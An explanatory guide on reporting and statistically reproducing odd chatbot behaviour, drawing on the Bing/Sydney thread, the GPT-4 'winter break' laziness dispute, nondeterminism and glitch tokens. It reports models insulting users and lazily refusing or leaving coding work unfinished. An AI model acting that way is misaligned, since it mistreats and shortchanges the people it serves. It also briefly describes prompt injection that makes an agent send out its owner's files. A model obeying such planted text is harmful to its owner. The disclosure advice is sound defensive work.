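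Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could verify the transcripts, which were pasted text, among the easiest kinds of record to fake. The best argument that they are authentic is their date. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* reports that the thread's edit history showed no changes to the question or the replies since they were posted. A hoaxer would therefore have had to guess, more than two months ahead, how Bing would talk in February, including its sentence patterns and the smiling emoji that ended most of its answers. Microsoft confirmed that it had tested Sydney in India but would not comment to Fortune on Gupta's exchange.

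Willison noted in an update that the forum was offline by July 14, 2025, but an archived copy preserved the thread. Without that copy, anyone checking the story would have to rely on news articles and their screenshots.

### Why a correct report had no effect

Gupta posted in the wrong place. The representative's job was to help customers with Microsoft products, and she evidently did not know this one existed. Her question was sensible, but a support forum is a poor way to reach the engineers who could have answered it.

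The post was also hard for newcomers to find and verify. Its title misspelled the code name, so anyone searching thread titles for "Sydney" would have missed it. The long quarrel about a robot showed how the chatbot behaved, but readers could not tell from it how often this happened or whether a politer user would have been treated the same way. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, so readers could easily dismiss its replies as provoked. Most people who found the thread could not try the chatbot themselves, because Microsoft had given the feature only to some users in a few markets.

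In tweets quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Parakhin called this kind of behavior "a genuine surprise" and said that Microsoft's team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). Insulting people for disagreeing with the chatbot might count as an RAI issue, but a team that sorts complaints by topic can easily file it under rudeness or leave it unclassified.

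The complaint was public on the company's own website, so Parakhin's "literally zero" can only have described the feedback his team had collected and recognized. When a developer reports that nobody has complained, it helps to know which channels it counted.

A better report from the user in India might still have changed nothing. The same LessWrong comments cite a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". If so, Microsoft launched despite a warning from the company that had built the model. The thread's obscurity explains why the public did not know, but it may be only part of why Microsoft did not act.

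### Where to send a report

Each channel has its own readers, and they see different evidence:

| Channel | Who reads it | What it passes on | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button or command | The developer's staff and sorting software | Usually the conversation itself, with technical details | The number of attempts, and what the user expected |
| GitHub issue | Engineers and other users | Logs, files and discussion | Hidden parts of the service, and users who are not programmers |
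| Public post | Anyone | Often one screenshot | Settings, earlier messages, failed attempts |
| Incident database | Researchers, journalists, officials | What happened and whom it harmed | Instructions for getting the behavior again |
| Bug bounty | Security and safety staff | Steps to reproduce, evidence of harm | Oddities that harm nobody |

Feedback buttons are more useful than their reputation suggests. Anthropic's postmortem of its 2025 faults explains that privacy controls limit when the company's engineers may read a conversation, especially one that no user has reported. Pressing the thumbs-down button, or using the `/bug` command in Claude Code, can give them the text they need. But other users can't see these reports, so they can't add a second sighting as they could on GitHub, where Stella Laurenzo published her audit of Claude Code sessions.

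Incident databases collect cases of harm so that others can learn from them. *To Err is AI* mentions two entries in the AI Incident Database about lawyers who submitted court briefs citing case law that language models had made up. Such an entry is useful to someone drafting rules for courts, but an engineer could not use it to fix anything.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 formal reporting systems run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, an American research organization, has 53. Most of the systems record the model's name but have no standard field for its version or how the user accessed it. Only three accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's vulnerability form, the AI Incident Database, and the CERT Coordination Center, which passes security reports between companies. The researchers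 found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, have a narrow scope. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe problems that reproduce consistently. The program covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's agent will read, but only if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, for example by using rude language. OpenAI's policy for cataloguing security vulnerabilities also excludes model behavior and hallucinations, and refers people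 to "dedicated channels".

These limits make sense for a program that pays cash, since a company can't pay for every report of a chatbot swearing. But the lighthouse, the goblins and probably Gupta's quarrel would be poor candidates for a reward. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. For a harmless anomaly, the feedback button plus a public post or GitHub issue is the better choice.

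*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposed a common system for reporting flaws in AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the plan combined a standard report template with legal protection for people who test models in good faith. It also included a center to pass reports between companies and keep a public record of known flaws and repairs. The template borrowed fields from software security to help developers reproduce problems and decide which to handle first.

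FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, grew out of this work and consultations with 49 experts. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so it has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Users first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and these three answers determine which fields appear. They can download the finished report without sending it to anyone, or send it to several companies and databases at once. It is still unknown whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that test to future work.

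### A bad report and a good one

Suppose that the lighthouse sentence appears in a chatbot called Quill. A frustrated user might post this:

> Quill has completely lost it since the update. Asked it about money and it starts going on about LIGHTHOUSES. Happens constantly. They obviously trained it on garbage. Screenshot below, anyone else??

All of this may be true, but nobody can check it. There have probably been several updates, "about money" could mean a thousand different prompts, and "constantly" might be twice. The remark about training will start an argument about a cause before anyone has established that the behavior recurs. A more patient user could write:

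> On December 2, 2026, at 09:14 UTC, I opened a new chat with Quill 4 in the Android app and sent "Convert 40 euros to dollars." The sum was correct, but the reply ended, "The lighthouse closes on Tuesdays." I expected only the sum. I was in Germany, using app version 7.3.1 in "Fast" mode, with memory and custom instructions off. The app showed no web search and didn't display the temperature. Between 10:00 and 12:00 UTC, I pasted the same message into 60 new chats in the app, and the lighthouse sentence appeared in 2 of them. It appeared in none of 60 new chats on the website with the same account. These counts exclude the first sighting. I haven't tested other accounts, other currencies, or iPhones. I have the text of all 121 chats, share links for the 3 with the sentence, and their conversation IDs. I don't know the cause, and I haven't posted this elsewhere yet.

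This took an afternoon at most, and a stranger can now repeat the test or extend it. The user was right not to conclude that the website didn't have the problem. If the sentence appeared there in one reply out of 30, as it did in the app, the chance of seeing none in 60 tries would be (29/30)^60, or about 13%. Listing the untested conditions also shows other people what to test next, so they can do more than report that they saw the same thing.

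### When to report privately first

A user should report a behavior to the developer first when a public description would help somebody hurt other people before a fix is ready. For example, if hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent send out its owner's files, posting the exact wording would show others how to steal files. The same applies to a way into other people's accounts, or to output that seems to contain a real person's private data. When the behavior is harmless, such as a model mentioning a lighthouse while converting currency, posting about it publicly is the quickest way to find others who have seen it.

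Longpre told Stanford HAI that when people discreetly email a developer about a flaw, the report is never seen again. Posting the flaw on social media doesn't ensure a repair either. Security researchers have spent three decades developing a compromise in which the finder tells the company first and publishes later. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure greatly sped up the release of fixes for ordinary software. Reporters who plan to publish should include the planned date in their report, because recipients told Longpre and colleagues that it is critical for deciding what to handle first. Of the forms in the survey, only CERT's and Google's had a place for it.

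People who deliberately look for flaws should also read the service's terms. Many AI companies restrict outside testing, and a tester acting in good faith may lose an account or face legal threats. The 2025 proposal included legal protection for this reason.

The one exception to the advice to save everything is sexual images of children, real or synthetic. If a chatbot produces them, keeping or forwarding them as evidence may itself be a crime. FLARE-AI does not accept reports of these images and tells users which authorities to contact instead.

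Sharing even an innocent chat can do harm. The first message may contain a diagnosis, a colleague's name or a password in a block of code, and a link to the whole conversation exposes all of it. Gupta wanted to report a rude chatbot and was named in the international press, and a technology site remarked on the swearing.

The easiest way to protect privacy is to try the prompt in a new chat that contains nothing personal, and to share that chat if the behavior appears. If the behavior appears only in the original chat, the reporter can replace private details with invented ones of the same kind and run the edited conversation again, since the edits change the model's input. If the behavior then disappears, the safest course is to send the original only to the developer and publish only a description, noting that outsiders cannot check it.

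## Reproducing a behavior that appears only some of the time

The user who reported the lighthouse sentence in Quill saw it in 2 of 60 new chats. Suppose a second user reads the report, asks the euro question five times and gets five correct sums with no lighthouse. If the sentence really appears in one reply out of 30, this will happen about 84% of the time. The second user may post "works fine for me", which is true but is weak evidence against the report. A fair test needs many more attempts, and the tester has to make some decisions before seeing any results.

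### Deciding what counts

It may seem obvious what counts as a lighthouse. But the 14th reply might end, "The museum is shut on Mondays," and the 31st might contain only a lighthouse emoji. A tester who hopes to confirm the flaw will want to count both, and a skeptic neither. It is safer to write down a rule before the first attempt:

> An occurrence is a reply with at least one statement unrelated to money or to the request. Error messages and replies that break off do not count as attempts.

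Under this rule the museum counts and the emoji doesn't. A narrower rule, which counts only replies containing the word "lighthouse", would be easier to apply but could miss a wider fault. Either rule works if the tester applies it consistently. If the rule works badly, the tester can change it, treat the earlier replies as a trial run and restart the count.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of how AI models behave under pressure, followed this order. The researchers wrote their hypotheses into the protocol before collecting data, and added one comparison after a small trial but before the full run. For the second half of the study, they registered their plan on the Open Science Framework, a public site that keeps dated copies. A user can get much the same benefit by posting the rule in a forum thread before starting.

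The plan should also state the number of attempts. Testers who keep trying until the behavior appears will always end with at least one occurrence, and stopping there exaggerates the rate. If the true rate is 2%, the rates they report will average about 8%.

### Running the attempts

A workable procedure for the lighthouse looks like this:

1. Open a new chat with memory and custom instructions off, and paste in the exact input.
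2. Save the reply under a number, however dull it is.
3. Do the same with a control input, which resembles the first but lacks the suspected trigger.
4. Alternate the two inputs until each has reached the planned number of attempts.
5. Score the replies.
6. Change one thing about the input or the settings, and repeat the whole test with new attempts.

Asking the same question 60 times in one chat does not give 60 separate attempts, because once the anomalous behavior appears in a conversation, it is more likely to appear again. Each attempt needs its own chat, but some behaviors appear only late in a long one. Retyping the user's messages won't recreate such a chat, since the model's replies will differ. Many APIs let a program send the whole saved conversation, including the model's earlier replies, and request only the next reply, so that each attempt starts from the same point.

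For the lighthouse sentence, a good control might be "Convert 40 ounces to grams." If the sentence appears just as often in those replies, currency isn't the cause, and the fault is wider than the first report suggested. A control also shows whether a word such as "delve" appears more often in the reported replies than in similar ones.

Alternating the inputs exposes both to similar conditions, so a change in the service is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the wording. If the tester instead sends 100 euro questions in the morning and 100 ounce questions in the afternoon, a software update at noon could create a difference unrelated to the wording. Alternation does not make the attempts fully independent, because a service may keep sending one user's requests to the same server.

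### Scoring without knowing which reply is which

A computer can search for the word "lighthouse", but a person has to judge whether a reply is hostile or lazy, and people tend to find what they expect. Blind scoring guards against this. A helper or a short program gives every reply a random number and keeps the key that links the numbers to the inputs. The scorer applies the written rule to the shuffled replies and opens the key only after scoring them all. If a reply repeats the suspect phrase, the helper or program should black it out, or the scorer will know which group the reply came from.

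Two scorers are better than one, but a high rate of agreement between them can be misleading when the behavior is rare. If each scorer marked 3% of the replies as hostile at random, they would still agree on about 94% of all replies, because both would leave most of them unmarked. The useful figure is the share of replies marked hostile by one scorer that the other also marked hostile.

Many testers now have a language model do the scoring. They should not tell it which input produced which reply, and they must keep its settings the same throughout. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that changing only the date in the hidden prompt altered some of a judge model's verdicts.

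### How many attempts are enough

Let p be the true occurrence rate. One attempt misses the behavior with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behavior appears in 2% of attempts, a careful tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 67% chance of never seeing it, because (0.98)^20 is about 0.67. For a behavior with rate p, the number of attempts n that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). At a rate of 2%, n is 148.3, so the tester needs 149 attempts.

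| True rate | Chance of at least one occurrence in 20 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

A handful of attempts is enough to reproduce behavior near the top of this table, such as a model's repeated failure to copy a particular string. People found glitch tokens by looking for that failure. For rare behavior, the number of attempts needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate at which the behavior occurs.

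The same formula applies when the behavior never appears. If the true rate were 14%, a run of 20 attempts with no occurrence would happen only about one time in twenty. Zero in 20 therefore makes rates above 14% unlikely but doesn't rule out lower ones. In the LessWrong test for goblins, GPT-5.5 named a giraffe in all ten attempts, which is compatible with a goblin rate of up to about 26% on that question.

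When the behavior does appear, the count gives an estimate with a margin on both sides. Three occurrences in 20 attempts make 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The lower end is the rate at which three or more occurrences in 20 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be that improbable. More attempts narrow the interval slowly:

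| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 15 in 100 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 150 in 1,000 | 15% | 13% to 17% |

In the report about Quill, the sentence appeared in 2 of 60 attempts, which gives an interval of about 0.4% to 11.5% for the true rate. A second tester planning for a rate of one in 30 might choose 90 attempts and think that was enough. But if the true rate were 0.4%, 90 attempts would miss the sentence about seven times in ten. It makes sense to plan for a rate well below the first estimate, especially because people tend to report a behavior just after seeing it unusually often.

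### Changing one thing at a time

Once the behavior has reappeared, the tester can look for what affects it by changing the prompt's wording or the model, one at a time. If both change together, either could explain a difference in the results.

Testers change the wording first because it is the easiest thing to change. The lighthouse tester might replace euros with yen, or "convert" with "what is". A small change sometimes makes a wrong answer right, but the fault may still be real. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article about an earlier dispute over declining quality, distinguishes a model's capability from its behavior, since a model may have an ability but not show it in response to a particular prompt.

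Changing the wording also helps when a test question has become famous, because a model that passes the famous version may still have the fault. Chatbots were once known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The blogger minimaxir thinks AI companies have probably since added that question to their training data, and suggests asking for the number of b's in "blueberry" instead.

To test whether the length of a chat affects the behavior, the tester can ask the same question at the start of one conversation and after 30 harmless messages in another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* describes a similar comparison, in which models received the same sentence of pressure either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up. The content of the earlier messages could also matter, so it is worth repeating the longer conversation with harmless messages on another subject.

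Lowering the temperature is useful only if the service applies the setting. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Someone who used it to compare temperature 0 with temperature 1 would be testing the same condition twice, and might conclude from the matching rates of the behavior that temperature made no difference.

Model versions are the hardest to compare later because companies withdraw old ones. If an API offers dated versions, the tester should specify one instead of requesting the latest.

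Some faults occur only when two conditions are present at once. For example, a lighthouse might appear in a model's output only when the user asks about euros in the mobile app. If changing either the currency or the device removes the behavior, a small table of all four combinations will show that both conditions are necessary.

### Comparing two rates

Suppose a tester suspects that the phrase "quick question" makes the lighthouse sentence more likely. The sentence appears in 12 of 100 replies with the phrase and 3 of 100 without it. This fourfold difference may be at least partly due to chance, because the counts are small and two samples from the same process would rarely match exactly.

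A standard way to check is to assume that the phrase has no effect and ask how surprising the gap would then be. If there is no effect, both groups have the same rate, and the best estimate of it is 15 occurrences in 200 replies, or 0.075. The expected size of chance differences between the groups, called the standard error, is

√(0.075 × 0.925 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.037.

The observed difference is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09. Dividing it by the standard error gives z ≈ 2.4, so the gap is 2.4 times the typical size of a chance difference. If the phrase had no effect, the probability p of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.016. (This p is different from the occurrence rate above.) The method is approximate, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.03. Both figures are below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

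That conclusion holds if "quick question" was the only phrase the tester tried. If it was the most striking of 20, the evidence is much weaker, because even if none of the phrases has any effect, the chance that at least one will reach a p of 0.016 or less is about 1 − 0.984^20, or 28%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and 0.016 is well above it.

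The count of 20 must include phrases the tester tried casually and gave up on, different ways of scoring, and any results the tester checked halfway through to decide whether to stop. The correction is strict, particularly when the comparisons overlap, so it will sometimes miss a real effect. A tester who had good reason to suspect one phrase from the start, and had written it down, needs no correction for that phrase.

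The phrase that did best in the first round needs to be tested again in one new comparison, using only new attempts and with their number fixed in advance. If the phrase has no effect, the new test has only a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction, no matter how many phrases the tester tried earlier.

The new test should be larger than the first. If the true rates are 12% and 3%, about 134 attempts per group give an 80% chance of a significant result. But the phrase that scored highest of 20 probably did so partly by luck, so the true difference may be smaller than the first test showed. If the true rates are 8% and 3%, the tester needs about 325 attempts per group for the same 80% chance.

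Zahran and colleagues used both safeguards. They searched for dates that would disturb the output of six open-weight models, then measured the effect on four sets of tasks, with 96 prompts per set that they had not used in the search. This gave 24 comparisons for each way of choosing a date, and they corrected for all 24. Some effects were large enough to remain statistically significant after the correction. Telling Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that the year was 3846 lowered its score on a set of multiple-choice questions by 36.5 percentage points.

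### Ten sightings a day

A tester who tries 20 phrases has 20 chances to mistake a coincidence for a real behavior, while the users of a popular chatbot together have millions. Nobody keeps a list of the chats in which nothing unusual happened.

Suppose a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day, and one in a million contains a sentence about lighthouses. About ten people would see it every day. Within a week there could be dozens of honest reports, some of them well documented, and the behavior would seem common to anyone reading them in one thread. Yet a user with ten conversations a day would wait an average of 270 years to see it. Several honest reports show that the behavior exists but not that it is common, because the number of reports depends on how many people use the chatbot as well as on the occurrence rate.

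This also explains why people who try to confirm such a report often fail. If every conversation had the same one-in-a-million chance of producing the sentence, a thousand attempts would have a 0.1% chance of success. But the chance may vary between conversations. Perhaps one conversation in 50,000 contains a particular kind of request, and the lighthouse appears in one in 20 of those. The overall rate is still one in a million, but someone who pastes in the exact input has a 95% chance of seeing the sentence within 59 attempts. Retrying the original input is therefore much more likely to reproduce the behavior than trying other questions.

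Selection bias can return when a community does the retrying. Suppose that 100 readers each make 20 attempts at a behavior with a true rate of 2%. About 33 of them will see it at least once. If only those 33 post their counts, the thread will show about 40 occurrences in 660 attempts, a rate of 6%, or three times the true rate. If all 100 post, the thread will show about 40 in 2,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 2.7%. An organizer can ask people to sign up before they start, then follow up with those who haven't reported their results.

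### The "winter break" test of December 2023

In late 2023 many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave short answers to programming requests or told people to finish the work themselves. Science Times (2023) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on December 8 and said it had not updated the model since November 11. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December, and was doing the same because its system prompt contained the date.

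Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. He gave the model the same programming task with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December, and collected 477 replies for each month. In the post that Willison (2023) quoted, the May replies averaged 4,298 characters and the December replies 4,086, a difference of about 5%. Lynch compared the averages with a t-test, which works much like the z calculation above but suits measurements such as length. The test gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

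Others could not reproduce this. *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, the Ximalaya Technology Team's digest of the discussion, reports that one user collected 80 replies for each month and got a p-value of about 0.089. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, wrote on December 12 that he "still can't reproduce at N=240". He had found that reply lengths did not follow a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) and argued that this ruled out a t-test. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo then used a test suited to such data and found no difference. However, TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break'* mentions one report of a successful reproduction.

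The sample size easily explains the smaller failure. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths of individual replies had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With 80 replies for each month, the standard error of the difference would be 630 × √(2/80), or about 100 characters. A real difference of 212 characters would reach significance only about 56% of the time, so a real effect could produce a p of 0.089.

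Arawjo's failure to reproduce the difference is harder to dismiss. If he collected 240 replies for each month, his test had about a 96% chance of detecting a difference as large as Lynch's. If he collected 240 in total, the chance was still about 74%. But his explanation for the disagreement is not very convincing. A t-test compares averages, and averages of hundreds of replies closely follow a bell curve even when the individual lengths don't, unless a few replies are enormously long. Ordinary skew would be unlikely to produce a p-value below one in four million if there were no real difference.

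With 477 independent replies for each month, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, although Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that it was small enough that it "could well just be due to chance". Lynch would have had to make more than 200,000 comparisons for a Bonferroni correction to make his result no longer significant. It is more plausible that the tests used different tasks, or reached a service that was behaving differently that day. If Lynch collected all the May replies before the December ones, a change in the service could also have caused the difference between the two groups.

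The test also lacked a control. Comparing May with December cannot show that winter matters, because any two dates might produce different text. A third system prompt dated in March would have helped. If the text produced for March had differed from May's as much as December's did, little evidence would have remained for the holiday theory.

Later experiments by Zahran and colleagues give reason to take that possibility seriously. They gave six open-weight models the same questions under nine real dates between 2024 and 2026. Switching dates changed a median of 6.6% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The overall score changed by only 2.3 percentage points because most of these changes canceled out. For one small Llama model, dates in January disturbed the output five times as much as a typical date did. The date can therefore affect a model's answers even if the model has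 learned nothing about holidays. A tester who cannot fix the date in the system prompt should at least run both inputs on the same day.

Even if Lynch's effect was real, 5% shorter replies didn't explain the refusals and unfinished work that users were reporting, and some of those reports came from November. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). The winter break hypothesis remained unproven.

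### Why answers vary even at temperature 0

Zahran and colleagues could attribute the differences to the date because they kept everything else the same. Their software always chose the most probable token, and when they repeated a run with the same date and setup, every answer was identical. Users of a shared service can't rely on getting identical answers, because even at temperature 0 the same input may produce different ones for a reason unrelated to random sampling.

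The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

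Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the order of additions varies mainly because servers process requests from different users together in batches of changing size. The software splits its sums differently for large and small batches, so the number of other people using the service at that moment can alter the last digits of a probability. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because a graphics chip does many things at once and the parts finish at unpredictable moments. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong, since a chip multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time.

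Usually this makes no difference, because the leading token is well ahead. But when two tokens are nearly tied, the last digits can decide which ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The model then continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then split over how they gave Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City". They split further later in the text. When the researchers replaced the software's arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

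The repair makes the model run more slowly. In another test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new routines. Other developers have adopted the method anyway. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely available program for running language models.

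Besides batching, the number and version of the graphics chips can change the answers, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found. Models that reason at length before answering were affected most, because a tiny rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different conclusion. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding shifts the probabilities, so it may also affect output at higher temperatures, where random choices would hide it.

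Some services have let users set a seed, a number that makes a repeated request use the same random picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls sampling but does not affect batching. OpenAI promised only that outputs would "mostly be identical" when the seed, the settings and a code identifying the server configuration all matched. Microsoft, which sells access to the same models, warned that some variation was still "not uncommon".

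One attempt at temperature 0 is not a complete test of a strange output. In the Feynman experiment, a tester who made 20 attempts would have had about an 85% chance of never seeing "New York City" at that point in the answer. Two different answers at temperature 0 also don't show that the company has secretly changed its model, because a busier server could cause the difference. Testers who need exact repeats can run an open-weight model with batch-invariant software on a fixed setup and publish the whole configuration, including the date.

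## Glitch tokens, from first sighting to known cause

Glitch tokens were much easier to test than the winter-break theory, whose supposed effect was small. In early 2023, OpenAI's models failed nearly every time people asked them to repeat certain strings. Within weeks, people had a list of the strings and a good candidate for the cause.

Researchers, rather than ordinary users, discovered the strings by accident. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported on two months' work at SERI-MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, where they were seeking ways to find inputs that produce a chosen output. They published on LessWrong, where readers tried the strings, found more and traced many to their origins.

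### An accident among the embeddings

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers start out random, and as training adjusts them, tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar embeddings. Each embedding is a point in a space with many dimensions (768 in the smallest GPT-2 model), where "Monday" lies close to "Tuesday".

Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to know whether neighborhoods in this space had a common theme. They sorted the tokens by k-means clustering, in which a program places some centers in the space, assigns every token to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its tokens, and repeats until the centers settle. They then looked up the token nearest to each center, expecting a typical member of the cluster. Instead the same few strings kept coming up, whatever the cluster was about, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp",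 " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the front of the first two is part of the token.)

They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens lay closest to zero. They then guessed that many of them lay close to the average position of all 50,257 tokens. This was true in GPT-J, an open-weight model with GPT-2's vocabulary, but in the largest GPT-2 model the odd tokens tended to lie as far from the average as possible.

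The two researchers had found strange-looking strings in strange positions, but they had not yet seen a model behave abnormally. They learned little from a web search about what the strings were, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute".

### Turning an odd reply into a test

ChatGPT was poorly suited to further investigation because it had no temperature setting and, as Rumbelow and Watkins noticed, was changing daily in ways they could not see. When given the string " Smartstocks", it first responded with "Followers", and a couple of weeks later with "406". Later still, it printed only an opening quotation mark. They moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and set the temperature to 0. They also wrote twelve versions of one request, all close to "Please can you repeat back the string", so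 that no result would depend on a single wording.

Repetition was a good choice of task. If they had asked what " SolidGoldMagikarp" meant, somebody would have had to judge the answers, whereas a computer can compare a repeated string with the original. The replies were odder than simple failure, though:

| String | Model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| " TheNitromeFan" | ChatGPT | "182" |
| " guiActiveUn" | ChatGPT | "reception" |
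| " guiActiveUn" | GPT-3 | "You are a banana." |
| " DevOnline" | GPT-3 | "dog" |
| "StreamerBot" | GPT-3 | "You're a jerk." |

Some replies varied between attempts even at temperature 0. For " guiActiveUn", GPT-3 produced "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected rounding errors, which also later caused the varying answers about Feynman.

Other people soon reproduced the behavior with their own accounts. In a thread on the discussion site Tildes, *SolidGoldMagikarp and other words that cause buggy behavior with ChatGPT*, a user asked about Smartstocks and got a reply about "406s". Several other strings produced only a single quotation mark. A LessWrong reader reproduced the wrong words and the broken-off answers on ChatGPT, but not the insults, which had come from GPT-3. When the reader switched to GPT-3, it also produced bizarre output.

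The exact characters in a prompt mattered a good deal. Another reader asked what would have happened if Paul Revere had shouted "two if by SolidGoldMagiKarp", with a capital K, and got a sensible answer. The capital letter makes the text divide into different tokens, so this isn't a counterexample. A stray quotation mark in one of Rumbelow and Watkins's prompts was a lucky mistake, because the reply was much less interesting without it.

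### Screening the whole vocabulary

Up to this point the strings had come from one accident of clustering, and there was no telling how many more existed. But OpenAI had published the vocabulary, so it was possible to try every token in it:

| Stage | Tokens remaining |
|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 50,257 |
| GPT-3 did not repeat the token at temperature 0 | a few thousand |
| ChatGPT also failed when given the suspects in lists of 50 | 374 |
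| Classed as "truly weird" | about 133 |
| Classed as "merely confused" | 241 |

The first pass disregarded differences in quotation marks and capital letters, because a model that returns "Hello" for "hello" has no interesting fault. The second pass took just 60 prompts if there were 3,000 suspects. This screening could miss glitch tokens, since any token that GPT-3 happened to repeat correctly never reached ChatGPT. The finders offered their list only as a starting point, and it grew from 133 entries to 141 as new cases came in.

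The list was unlikely to contain many coincidences, even though testing 50,000 candidates would normally produce plenty. Both models repeated ordinary tokens almost without fail, and a string stayed on the list only if both failed to repeat it.

A "merely confused" token is usually part of a familiar word and seldom appears by itself. ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". It was easy to get ChatGPT to write those letters within the longer word, but very hard to get it to write them alone. The tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins called "truly weird" made ChatGPT stall or substitute something unrelated, or made GPT-3 respond with something insulting, sinister or bizarre.

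A program can detect that "physics" differs from "ysics", but a person has to judge whether a reply is sinister, and some entries on the published list are debatable. One is " practition", which looks like a piece of "practitioner" and could have been grouped with "ysics". Another is the ordinary Chinese character for "sky", which ChatGPT repeated and translated correctly when a reader tried it. A later post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, acknowledged "degrees of glitchiness" and said it was hard to know where to draw the line. This makes any total uncertain but hardly affects whether the flaw is real, because "distribute" is clearly the wrong answer.

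### Strings that the model had hardly ever seen

The proposed cause depends on the order of the steps in building a model. Developers first make a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes, which correspond roughly to characters. It finds the most common pair of neighboring units in a sample of text, joins them into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Any string that is common enough in the sample can become a single token, even if it is useless.

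The model is trained later, perhaps on different text. Whenever a token occurs in that text, training improves its embedding. If the token hardly ever occurs, its embedding never comes to represent anything in particular. When a user then types " SolidGoldMagikarp", the model receives the number 43453 instead of 18 characters and has no access to the letters.

Many of the strings looked as if they came from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a partial explanation, that the developers might have left these sources out when they selected the training text.

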